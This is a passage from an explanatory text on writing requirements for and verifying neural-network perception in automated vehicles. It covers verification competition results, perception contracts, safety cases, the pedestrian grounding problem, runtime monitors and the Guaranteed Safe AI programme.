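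The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 properties in the main track. This share would be lower for arbitrary networks and images, because the people who propose the problems choose many that they expect the tools to solve. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its two developers had a language model write it over two months.

A verifier can be wrong, too. The organisers counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Rounding also causes disagreements between verifiers. On 50 properties about adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a distance from the one ahead, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, but two other tools reported 17 counterexamples, so at least one property has both a "proof" and a "counterexample". The rules allow this for borderline cases, where the network's output breaks the property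 only within a tolerance of 0.0001.

Training a network to be provably robust also lowers its accuracy. One network trained this way classifies 83.5% of a standard set of small photographs correctly. For 66.0% of the photographs, it is both correct and provably robust to changes of up to 2 in each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255. A network of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8, classifies 57.2% correctly and is provably robust to those changes on 35.5%. A shadow or a wet lens changes colour values by much more than 8.

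A network can also be robust but wrong. A detector that outputs 30 m for every image is perfectly robust, because the formula compares $f(x')$ with $f(x)$ rather than with the true gap. Engineers can replace $f(x)$ with the true gap for images where they have measured it. The proof then covers those images and images very close to them, but a new photograph from the road will almost never be that close.

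### Drawn images

Another way to give images a meaning is to put an image-generating network in front of the detector. In one set of competition problems, the generator receives a distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings, and draws a vehicle at that distance. A second network then estimates the distance from the drawing. The verifier treats both as a single network with five inputs, so the property resembles those for ACAS Xu. If the requested distance lies in a small range, the estimate must lie in a slightly larger one. The best tools proved 8 of 21 such properties, refuted 12 and left one open.

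This is close to what the automated car needs, but the guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce. If the generator never learned to produce a car with bicycles on the back, the proof doesn't cover that case. A counterexample is also ambiguous, because the generator may have placed the car at the wrong distance.

### Detections that persist

Other requirements only compare the detector's outputs with one another, so they don't need the true distance. For example, if the detector reports a car 30 m ahead in one image, it must report that car again in the next, a tenth of a second later, unless something hides it.

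Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, developed *spatio-temporal perception logic* for such statements. It has the usual operators for time, but it can also refer to every object in an image, remember an object from an earlier image and compare the boxes that the detector draws around objects. FRETish and signal temporal logic have no "for every object". A simplified version of one of their formulas is:

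$$G\;\forall c\,\big((\textit{confident}(c) \wedge \textit{away\_from\_edge}(c) \wedge X\,\textit{absent}(c)) \to \textit{hidden}(c)\big)$$

If the detector detects object $c$ with high confidence, $c$ is not near the edge of the image, and $c$ is absent from the next image, then another object must be hiding it. Another object counts as hiding $c$ if its box, in either image, overlaps the box around $c$.

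Hekmatnejad and colleagues applied this formula to KITTI, a public collection of recorded drives in which people labelled the objects. They found inconsistent uses of the label "largely occluded" in 17 of the 21 recordings. In one recording of 390 images, their tool took less than two seconds to flag three images, each with a car whose label didn't fit the others. A detector trained on these labels would learn from the inconsistencies.

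They also ran a detector on six consecutive images. It classified one road user as a cyclist, then as a pedestrian in the third image, and as a cyclist again in the fourth. A score that treats each image separately would count one mistake, but the changing classification is itself a problem for a car that has to predict where somebody is going. When an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018, its sensors had detected her, but the software kept changing its classification of her and so could not predict her path.

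Consistency is a weaker requirement than correctness. A detector that always overestimates the gap by 16 m can pass every consistency check, and one that detects nothing passes vacuously. The formulas also assume that a tracker gives each object the same identity in every image. If the tracker confuses two cars, the check may report a false disappearance or miss a real one.

### Which errors can the car tolerate?

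The requirement "no collision" can provide the missing link to the truth. Engineers start from it and work backwards to the detector. Let $d$ be the true gap, $m$ the measured gap and $d_{\min}$ the minimum distance from responsibility-sensitive safety, which was 40.4 m for two cars at 20 m/s. Under that model, the car avoids a collision if it starts braking within 0.5 seconds of the true gap falling below $d_{\min}$. Suppose the controller brakes whenever the reading is below $d_{\min} + 5$ m. The detector then has to satisfy

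$$d < d_{\min} \;\to\; m < d_{\min} + 5.$$

A statement like this, which limits a perception component's output based on the true state of the world, is a *perception contract*. It is less strict than a fixed bound on the error. At a true gap of 40 m, the detector may overestimate by about 5 m. At 20 m it may overestimate by 25 m, because the car still brakes, and at 100 m no error can violate the contract. Underestimates can't violate it either, but they make the car brake unnecessarily, so the engineers would add a limit for them.

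The deadline also leaves some room for missed detections. Suppose the camera takes ten images per second, and the computer and brakes need 0.3 seconds to respond. In the worst case, the gap becomes unsafe just after an image. The next image comes 0.1 seconds later, and the one after that at 0.2 seconds, which is just in time. The car can therefore tolerate one bad reading but not two in a row. With one step per image, *unsafe* for $d < d_{\min}$ and *short* for $m < d_{\min} + 5$, the requirement becomes:

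$$G\big(\textit{unsafe} \to (\textit{short} \vee X\,\textit{short})\big)$$

This is enough only if the controller doesn't release the brakes after a single long reading, so the two teams still have to agree on that.

Engineers can also take the consequences of errors into account during training. Ordinary training penalises a missed car at 10 m much like a missed car at 100 m. In *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Lane and colleagues (2024) placed a detector in a driving simulator and adjusted it according to how badly the simulated car broke four rules: avoid collisions, keep clear of obstacles, don't brake unnecessarily and keep making progress. The adjusted detectors led to safer driving than the originals. Without the braking rule, a detector could score well on collisions by reporting obstacles everywhere. The method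 assumes that the controller would break no rules if it received perfect information, and it provides no guarantees about the adjusted detector.

### Generated assumptions and the taxiing aircraft

Working backwards by hand is hard for a larger system. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) automates this. Its program leaves out the network, analyses the rest of the system and computes the *weakest assumption*, which is the set of all network output sequences that keep the system safe. The case study is an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using TaxiNet, a network that uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and how far its heading is off.

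A toy version shows the idea. An aircraft starts on the centre line and must stay within 2 m of it. At each step the network reports "left", "centre" or "right", and the controller moves the aircraft 1 m the other way, or not at all for "centre". After three reports of "left" in a row, the aircraft is 3 m to the right of the line. The weakest assumption is that at every step $k$

$$\big|\#\text{left}_k - \#\text{right}_k\big| \le 2,$$

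where $\#\text{left}_k$ and $\#\text{right}_k$ count the reports so far. Every network that satisfies this keeps the aircraft safe, and every network that violates it doesn't. The assumption mentions neither images nor true positions, so a monitor on board can check it from the network's outputs alone and block the third "left" before the controller acts on it. Păsăreanu and colleagues propose using their assumptions as monitors in this way, and also extracting local specifications from them for training and testing.

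A network that ignores the camera and always reports "centre" satisfies the toy assumption. This is safe only because nothing else moves the aircraft. If the wind can push the aircraft 1 m either way at each step, no fixed sequence of reports guarantees safety, because the right report depends on where the wind has pushed the aircraft. The assumption must then refer to the aircraft's true position, which the monitor can't observe.

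The verification competition includes a related taxiing problem. An image generator replaces the camera, and the combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's position, its heading error and two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that vary the scene. Each property requires the steering output to stay within a margin of a simple linear formula, so that engineers can analyse the aircraft with the formula instead of the network. Of 60 such properties, 59 hold and one does not, and nine tools settled them all. Farrell and colleagues describe a similar combination for an underwater vehicle that follows pipes, where engineers verified both the networks that interpret sonar images and parts of the complete control loop.

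### How often is the error too large?

Engineers can estimate how often the detector's reading is off by more than 2 m within the operational design domain, whereas judging whether the detector is correct would require a definition of correct for every possible image. To estimate the error rate, they drive with a laser that measures the true gap. The 2 m bound is stricter than the contract above, but it is simple to test. They can also count how often two consecutive bad readings occur while the gap is unsafe, which is the more specific event that matters for safety.

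Showing that a failure rate is below $p$ takes about $3/p$ independent tests if none fail, or about $4.7/p$ if one fails, by the rule from the discussion of trace links. For a rate of one in a million, that is about 3 million or 4.7 million tests.

If a random sample of driving is impractical, engineers can test each condition separately and weight each result by how often the condition occurs. Consecutive images from one drive are not independent, so the 6,000 images in ten minutes of video count as far fewer than 6,000 tests. Retraining changes the detector, so engineers need to test it again. If they have used the old test images to find and fix faults, they need new images as well.

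### From a crash rate to an error rate

A measured error rate is useful only if somebody knows what rate is acceptable. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, found that published safety cases usually leave this out. They cite an earlier template with sample claims that the vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles and that its detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template does not include an explanation of how the detection rate affects the crash rate.

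Their *integration safety case for perception* fills the gap. Its top claim is a bound on the probability of a crash caused by a misperception, assuming that everything else in the vehicle works as designed. The engineers break this claim down as follows:

1. Hazard analysis identifies scenarios in which wrong behaviour leads to a crash, such as turning left in front of oncoming traffic.
2. For each scenario, analysis and experiments determine which sequences of misperceptions would cause that behaviour. A scenario together with its sequences is a *hazardous misperception pattern*.
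3. The engineers divide each pattern by conditions that affect only perception, such as rain or low sun.
4. They reduce each part to error rates for single images, which they can measure in tests.

In simplified form, with $s$ for scenarios, $c$ for conditions and $m_s$ for the misperceptions that are dangerous in scenario $s$:

$$P(\text{crash}) \;\le\; \sum_s P(s) \sum_c P(c \mid s)\; P(m_s \mid s, c)$$

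Every step above the measurements is a deduction, so uncertainty comes only from the underlying evidence. But that evidence includes a claim that the list of dangerous sequences is complete for each scenario, which is harder to support than an error rate.

To use invented numbers, suppose a hard stop by the car ahead makes the automated car's gap unsafe once every 10 hours, and the target is at most one resulting crash in 10 million hours. The dangerous pattern, bad readings in both of the first two images, may then occur in at most one in a million of these events. If low sun is present in 10% of them, the engineers could allow a probability of 5.5 in a million in low sun and 0.5 in a million otherwise, because $0.1 \times 5.5 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 1$.

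The engineers need to know how errors cluster to find the permitted error rate per image. The overall limit is one in a million. If the two readings fail independently, a failure rate of one in 1,000 per image is low enough, since $0.001^2$ is one in a million, and 3,000 independent images without a failure would support that rate. If half of all bad readings are followed by another, the rate per image has to be below two in a million, and the engineers need 1.5 million independent images. They can't distinguish these two detectors by measuring only the share of bad images.

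### What practitioners do instead

Developers of perception systems rarely work this way, at least according to *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn et al., 2023). The researchers interviewed 19 practitioners from five companies in seven sessions between December 2021 and April 2022, recruiting them mostly through contacts in the Swedish car industry.

The interviewees tried to break requirements down. One described starting from "no collision more than once in a billion hours" and dividing it among the parts of the system. Another could work out roughly the accuracy a function needs, but not how precisely people must then draw the bounding boxes in the training images. A third rejected the usual approach because "it will be impossible to capture the behavior of autonomous vehicle with requirements".

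In place of complete requirements at the start, they described several practices:

- They collect driving scenarios, derive rough requirements from them and refine these after each round of simulation or road tests. As one put it, "we have to learn through testing".
- They use the operational design domain to plan data collection. If the detector does badly at night or in snow, they select more images from those conditions.
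- They run several sensors and algorithms in parallel, so that no single one has to meet an extreme requirement.

Learning through testing makes sense when nobody can foresee every situation, and it resembles the search for missing assumptions after a near miss. But the collected scenarios can become the specification, so that a car passes if it handles the known cases. One interviewee asked how to tell whether the children in the data are varied enough, as well as numerous enough, and had no way to measure their variety.

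Parallel sensors, like consecutive images, help only to the extent that their failures are independent. Thick fog can blind two cameras at once, so engineers have to measure how often the cameras fail together.

Another interviewee asked whether a detector would be good enough if it found every object but half of its detections were false. For the automated car, the answer depends on where the false detections appear and how long they last, so it can't be determined from the detector's scores alone. A falsely detected car 100 m away doesn't trigger the brakes, but one 20 m away causes an emergency stop on a motorway, possibly with another car close behind.

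## The argument that learned behaviour cannot be fully specified

The practitioner who thought it impossible to capture an autonomous vehicle's behaviour with requirements could support that view with the following argument:

1. To verify a component fully, engineers need a formal statement of its correct behaviour on every input.
2. For a component that interprets images, this statement must define concepts such as "pedestrian" in terms of pixels.
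3. No such definition exists, because every attempt rests on further undefined concepts, such as "leg" or "head".
4. Engineers use training exactly where they lack such definitions.

If all four statements are true, these components cannot be fully formally verified. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, set out most of this reasoning in a study of ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars. The standard assumes that developers can specify a component completely. They estimate that only about half of its verification and testing methods still apply without a specification, even if people can understand how the component works. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, list the lack of a complete specification among the main reasons the standard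 doesn't fit perception.

### Is a complete specification necessary?

Salay and Czarnecki call a specification complete if it permits exactly one output for each legal input. By that definition, even "the measured gap is off by at most 2 m" is incomplete, because it permits a range of readings. Safety rarely requires more than a partial specification like this. For example, the perception contract for the automated car allows any error when the car ahead is 100 m away.

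However, the useful partial statements still refer to the world. "If the true gap is unsafe, the reading must be short" ignores most errors, but to check it on an image, a program has to determine whether the image shows a car and how far away it is. The partial statement is shorter than a complete specification, but it still depends on the undefined concept of a car. Robustness properties avoid that concept, so a detector can satisfy them and still be wrong.

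### What is a pedestrian?

Salay and Czarnecki test the idea of a definition with a formula for "pedestrian". Slightly simplified, it requires an image $I$ to contain two legs, two arms, a torso and a head that belong together:

$$\exists\, l, l', a, a', t, h \in I:\; \textit{Leg}(l) \wedge \textit{Leg}(l') \wedge \textit{Arm}(a) \wedge \textit{Arm}(a') \wedge \textit{Torso}(t) \wedge \textit{Head}(h) \wedge \textit{Connected}(l, l', a, a', t, h)$$

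with $l \ne l'$ and $a \ne a'$. A person understands this at once, but a program can't evaluate it on an array of pixels until somebody defines *Leg*. Defining a leg as a thigh, a knee and a shin only adds three more undefined words. Salay and Czarnecki call this the *grounding problem*, after a similar question in cognitive science about how symbols connect to the things they stand for.

One proposal is to describe the human body as a wire frame of jointed parts, which a program can match against an image. One such method, the Deformable Part Model, has worked well for detecting pedestrians, but it learns part of its wire frame from examples. Checking a detector against it would therefore mean comparing one trained model with another.

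The formula was only meant to pick out things that are very likely pedestrians, not all of them. Czarnecki and Salay (2018), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, gave a definition in words: a pedestrian is a person in the road who is neither riding nor inside a vehicle. The two definitions disagree on some hard cases:

| Case | Visible legs, arms, torso and head? | A person in the road, not riding or in a vehicle? |
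|---|---|---|
| Someone crossing in a dinosaur costume | no | yes |
| A pedestrian's reflection in a shop window | yes | no |
| A mannequin in a shop window | yes | no |
| A cyclist walking a bicycle across the road | yes | yes |
| Someone crossing in a wheelchair, with one arm missing | no | yes, unless a wheelchair is a vehicle |

Anyone who knows what is in the street can apply the definition in words to the costume, the reflection and the bicycle. The definition does not settle the wheelchair case, and taken literally it excludes a child on the kerb who is about to run into the road, but engineers can fix both problems by changing the wording. The claim that no definition exists is therefore too strong if it is about the concept.

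The definition in words doesn't provide a test on pixels, and for some images no such test is possible. A distant mannequin and a distant person standing still can produce the same image. The right answer then depends on something the image doesn't contain, so no formula over pixels could give it, however well "leg" is defined. Czarnecki and Salay accordingly list distance, poor light and hidden body parts as a source of uncertainty separate from vague concepts. Context can help, such as a rule that nothing inside a shop window is a pedestrian, but then the program has to recognise shop windows.

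### Data and people as the reference

Salay and Czarnecki object to using labelled images instead of definitions as the standard of correctness. They argue that a specification is valuable because it covers a possibly infinite set of inputs, whereas a data set covers only the images in it. A network's outputs also tend to match the labels of the images it was trained on, so checking it against those images proves little. Testing it on separate images is fairer but gives only a statistical result.

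The images can also leave out whole kinds of situations. Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020) argue in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* that nobody can list an operational design domain completely, because anything physically possible can happen on a road. Their example is a motorway, where the law forbids cyclists and pedestrians. A team that collects typical motorway images may have none that show a driver walking away from a broken-down car.

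People who label images don't always agree. Czarnecki and Salay attribute this to unclear concepts, unclear images and plain mistakes. A team can measure the disagreement and sharpen its definition where the concept is unclear, for instance by deciding how to label people in wheelchairs. The remaining disagreement limits what a test can show. If two careful people give different labels to one image in 1,000, testing a system against those labels can't establish that its error rate is one in a million.

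Human performance offers another reference. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, start from the idea that a change to an image that doesn't affect people's answers shouldn't affect the network's either. They showed altered photographs to about 2,000 people, who had to recognise cars. The eight kinds of alteration included frost, blur, noise and changes in brightness. A score $\Delta_v$ measures how much an alteration degrades the image for a human viewer, where 0 means no visible loss. For frost, the experiment gave a limit of 0.84, which leads to this requirement:

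$$\text{accuracy on frosted images with } \Delta_v \le 0.84 \;\ge\; \text{accuracy on the original images}$$

A second version of the requirement needs no correct labels because it compares the network's answers before and after the change. Its limit for frost is 0.91. Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers this way and found weaknesses that existing methods had missed. The image changes are far larger than the barely visible ones in most robustness proofs, so the requirement is closer to real weather.

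The requirement is exact and a program can test it, but it sets a relative standard. A network that recognises 60% of cars in clear photographs passes if it still recognises 60% through frost. The experiment replaces the definition of a car with people's answers, which works because people rarely disagree about ordinary cars. They may disagree, or all be wrong, about a reflection or a costume. Single photographs also leave out movement, which often shows a driver that the "mannequin" is alive.

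### Learned methods for rules that people can write down

The last premise, that engineers use training exactly where they lack a definition, is the weakest. A planner that decides when to brake and accelerate may be a neural network because smooth driving in traffic is hard to program, yet engineers can state exactly what distance it must keep.

Let $B$ be the gap that would remain if both cars braked to a standstill from this moment, the automated car at 4 m/s² and the car ahead at 8 m/s²:

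$$B = d - \left(\frac{v_r^2}{2 \cdot 4} - \frac{v_f^2}{2 \cdot 8}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the true gap, $v_r$ the speed of the automated car and $v_f$ the speed of the car ahead. At 20 m/s and a gap of 45 m, $B$ is 20 m. Suppose that $B$ is positive at the start, and that from every state with a positive $B$ the planner's next action keeps it positive, whatever the car ahead does within its limit. Then $B$ stays positive throughout the drive and the cars never touch, and showing this does not require defining how the planner makes its decisions.

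A function like $B$ is a *certificate*, an object whose existence implies the property that engineers want. For more complicated systems, people may be unable to write one by hand. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), a plan for a British research programme, proposes training a second network to find the certificate and having a small, trusted program check it, because checking a certificate is much easier than finding one.

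Salay and Czarnecki want developers to program any component whose safety requirement they can specify completely, and to train only the rest. This makes sense if the specification fixes every output, because such a specification is almost a program. A rule about distance leaves most of the planner's behaviour open, so it doesn't give developers this reason to avoid training.

Software without learned components can also lack a definition. *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from the formal verification company Galois, points out that web browsers, word processors and even the PDF format have no coherent formal specification. PDF readers repair faulty documents so that users can open them, and each reader does it differently. Nobody can say whether most files in a large collection of PDFs are valid. Galois worked on a formal specification of PDF for several years, but the result neither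 matched existing readers nor settled what readers should do. The essay therefore expects that once machines can produce proofs easily, there will be little left to prove after compilers and operating-system kernels.

The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its last premise suggests. Nobody can prove that a component, learned or hand-written, finds every pedestrian in every image. But many other statements about learned components can still be proved, including some that matter for safety.

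### Policies without a measured gap

All of this assumes the car has separate parts. In *end-to-end* driving, one network turns camera images directly into steering and braking commands. Many robots now use similar networks, called policies, to turn images and spoken instructions into movements. Such a network has no output called "measured gap", so the contract between detector and planner has nothing to refer to. Some of its internal numbers may represent something like the gap, but nobody has specified which ones, and retraining can change them. Salay and Czarnecki left these systems out of their analysis because it covers only networks that serve as one component of a designed architecture.

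Engineers can still write requirements at the network's boundary. Some restrict the outputs alone, such as a limit on how quickly the steering may change. Others compare outputs. Salay and Czarnecki call a property an *equivariant* if a certain change in the input must produce a certain change in the output:

$$F(g(I)) = g'(F(I))$$

For example, $g$ could mirror the image and $g'$ reverse the steering. The mirrored image shows traffic on the other side of the road, so a car that has learned to keep right should not obey the rule everywhere.

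Requirements can also concern the car's movement, which instruments outside the network can measure. One example is a minimum following distance. A simulator or a separate radar can provide the distance to the vehicle ahead, even though the network never outputs it.

Engineers can enforce a requirement on the road by adding a monitor and a simple backup controller. Ammann describes such systems, where the guarantee covers the main controller, the monitor and the backup together. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* explains a version that treats the main controller, a neural network, as a black box. The monitor checks only whether the backup could still keep the system safe after the network's action, not whether the action is good.

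The minimum distance from responsibility-sensitive safety can serve as this check. At 20 m/s it was 40.4 m, or 42.4 m with a sensor error of 2 m, and it allowed for half a second of acceleration at up to 2 m/s². If the radar reads 43 m, the network can control the car for the next half second, provided the monitor limits the car's acceleration to 2 m/s². If the radar reads 42 m, the backup takes over and brakes at 4 m/s² or harder. This works for any network, including one nobody understands, as long as the handover is immediate and the car ahead stays within its assumed limit.

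The monitor needs its own perception, so engineers must still define what it should detect, but this definition can be simpler. According to Salay and Czarnecki, engineers can specify "detect obstacles within 10 metres" precisely and program it with radar or laser sensors. Every pedestrian is an obstacle, so a car that avoids all obstacles avoids all pedestrians. However, the car will also brake unnecessarily, for instance for a cardboard box. The method also fails where the car must treat people differently from objects, as when it can't avoid hitting one of two obstacles.

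Requirements for robot policies can be divided in the same way. Engineers can limit the force that a dressing robot applies to an arm and enforce the limit with a force sensor. No such sensor exists for whether the sleeve is on properly, so checking that again depends on images and people's judgement.

### Learning requirements from failures

If nobody can write the full requirements in advance, engineers can try to find the missing ones through failures. Bennaceur and colleagues built a framework called REAL around this idea and applied it to their simulated braking system. A simulator helps with the grounding problem, because the program that draws a child also knows where the child is. The framework repeats four steps:

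1. A program generates scenarios from a grammar, a list of permitted pedestrians, surroundings and behaviours, and favours those in which the car breaks a requirement.
2. Engineers set aside failures outside the intended operating conditions.
3. They group the remaining failures by the condition that caused them, such as a pedestrian who appears small in the image.
4. They change the training data, the network, the rest of the car or the requirements, and test again.

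At first, the car hit the child in every run of the failing scenarios. The researchers then tried several changes:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| A larger detector | more accurate, but the car still braked too late at short distances |
| Further training on 1,000 labelled examples of children | no collisions with children in normal weather, and successful braking in moderate fog |
| Further training on 50 labelled failures | almost no improvement |
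| Gentle braking from 30% confidence and full braking above 85% | collisions with children in 2 of 25 runs (8%) |

They also wrote down limits for visibility, response time and confidence that the original requirements had lacked.

The improvement is large, but with 2 collisions in 25 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 23% at 95% confidence. Even 25 runs without a collision would only show that the rate is below about 11%. Bennaceur and colleagues attribute the larger detector's results to its longer computing time, but this is doubtful because the difference was 1.6 milliseconds per image, in which a car at 20 m/s travels 3 cm. The results for the 30% threshold also don't include how often the car braked unnecessarily, which was one of the original faults.

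The second step needs the most care. Bennaceur and colleagues treated extreme fog as outside the car's operating conditions and 50% fog as within them. Such a boundary is legitimate if the car can recognise extreme fog and refuses to drive in it. Without that requirement, engineers could excuse any failure by declaring it out of scope.

The search covers only failures that the grammar can express, so Bennaceur and colleagues don't claim that it finds every failure. Including a dog running into the road, for example, would require a larger grammar. They also can't guarantee that the repetition ends, because a repair may cause new failures. No practitioners took part. The experiment didn't compare REAL with another process, so ordinary testing and retraining might have done as well. For end-to-end driving, the search would work much as before, but the braking rule would not, because it depends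 on a detector that reports its confidence.

### Guarantees relative to a world model

A more ambitious response is to include the world in the proof. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that powerful AI systems should come with quantitative safety guarantees, as aircraft and nuclear power plants do. Their proposal has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
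- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or limits the probability that it doesn't.

In Jackson's notation, the world model belongs to $E$ and the safety specification to $R$. A proof about an end-to-end car could cover collisions only if it included a world model; otherwise it could only relate commands to images. Dalrymple and colleagues consider testing alone insufficient because testers can miss failures and conditions change. For example, human drivers may start to behave more aggressively around automated cars after a million safe miles.

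Their proposal doesn't remove the grounding problem. They rank specifications on a scale from 0 (no specification) to 7 (a complete account of everything people might want). At level 4, the specification is a logical formula in which neural networks define some of the human concepts. A proof that a car never hits a "pedestrian" would cover only what the network recognises as a pedestrian, so it might not cover the person in the dinosaur costume.

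Critics have concentrated on the world model. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that such proofs "will not be guarantees about the world itself", only about a simplified version of it. He gives the example of the Mars rover Perseverance's lander, for which the guarantee covered the onboard software but not the landing. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that one proposed use in biology would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't see it as a substitute for work on AI safety.

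*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that the guarantees concern a model, but replies that the model must be sound but need not be exact. For example, the model may state that a temperature stays below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature. A monitor can compare the model with reality and switch to a safer mode if they diverge. Martinez Suñe adds, in answer to Dickson, that the approach doesn't depend on a failure rate of zero, because a specification can include probabilities.

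Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Uncertainty about the model can enter the guarantee. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a property proved for $n$ steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million and there are ten steps per second, this is about 96.5% for an hour of driving. The difficulty is justifying the value of $\varepsilon$, which no proof can supply.

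The reply is convincing where engineers can measure what they need to bound, such as how hard drivers brake. Even then, a bound wide enough for every case can be useless, like the 206 m following distance that allowed for ice. For a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, nobody knows which quantities to bound, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that such a guarantee would take a very detailed world model. The critics' objection is therefore much stronger against guarantees for general-purpose AI than against guarantees for a car's distance controller.

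The largest test of the idea was to be Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Dalrymple directed. In April 2025, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) announced that nine teams would develop methods for quantitative guarantees in safety-critical uses. The programme later cancelled its plan to fund specialised machine learning because, as Dalrymple explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), general AI models were improving so quickly that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway.

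Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes that the £18 million set aside for this work went into tools for modelling and proof. The original plan also aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". Ammann now thinks a timely international agreement on this is less likely. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has dropped a second round of funding for physical applications, though existing projects will run to their planned end. It is instead spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects that use AI to prove properties of real software and hardware. The programme ends in late 2027.

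ARIA's stated reason is the speed of AI progress, not the critics' objections. But cryptographic libraries and operating-system kernels are among the few kinds of system that Galois considers naturally suited to formal specification. Success with them would show that AI can make proofs practical for important software, but it would not show whether anyone can build an adequate world model for a street with pedestrians.
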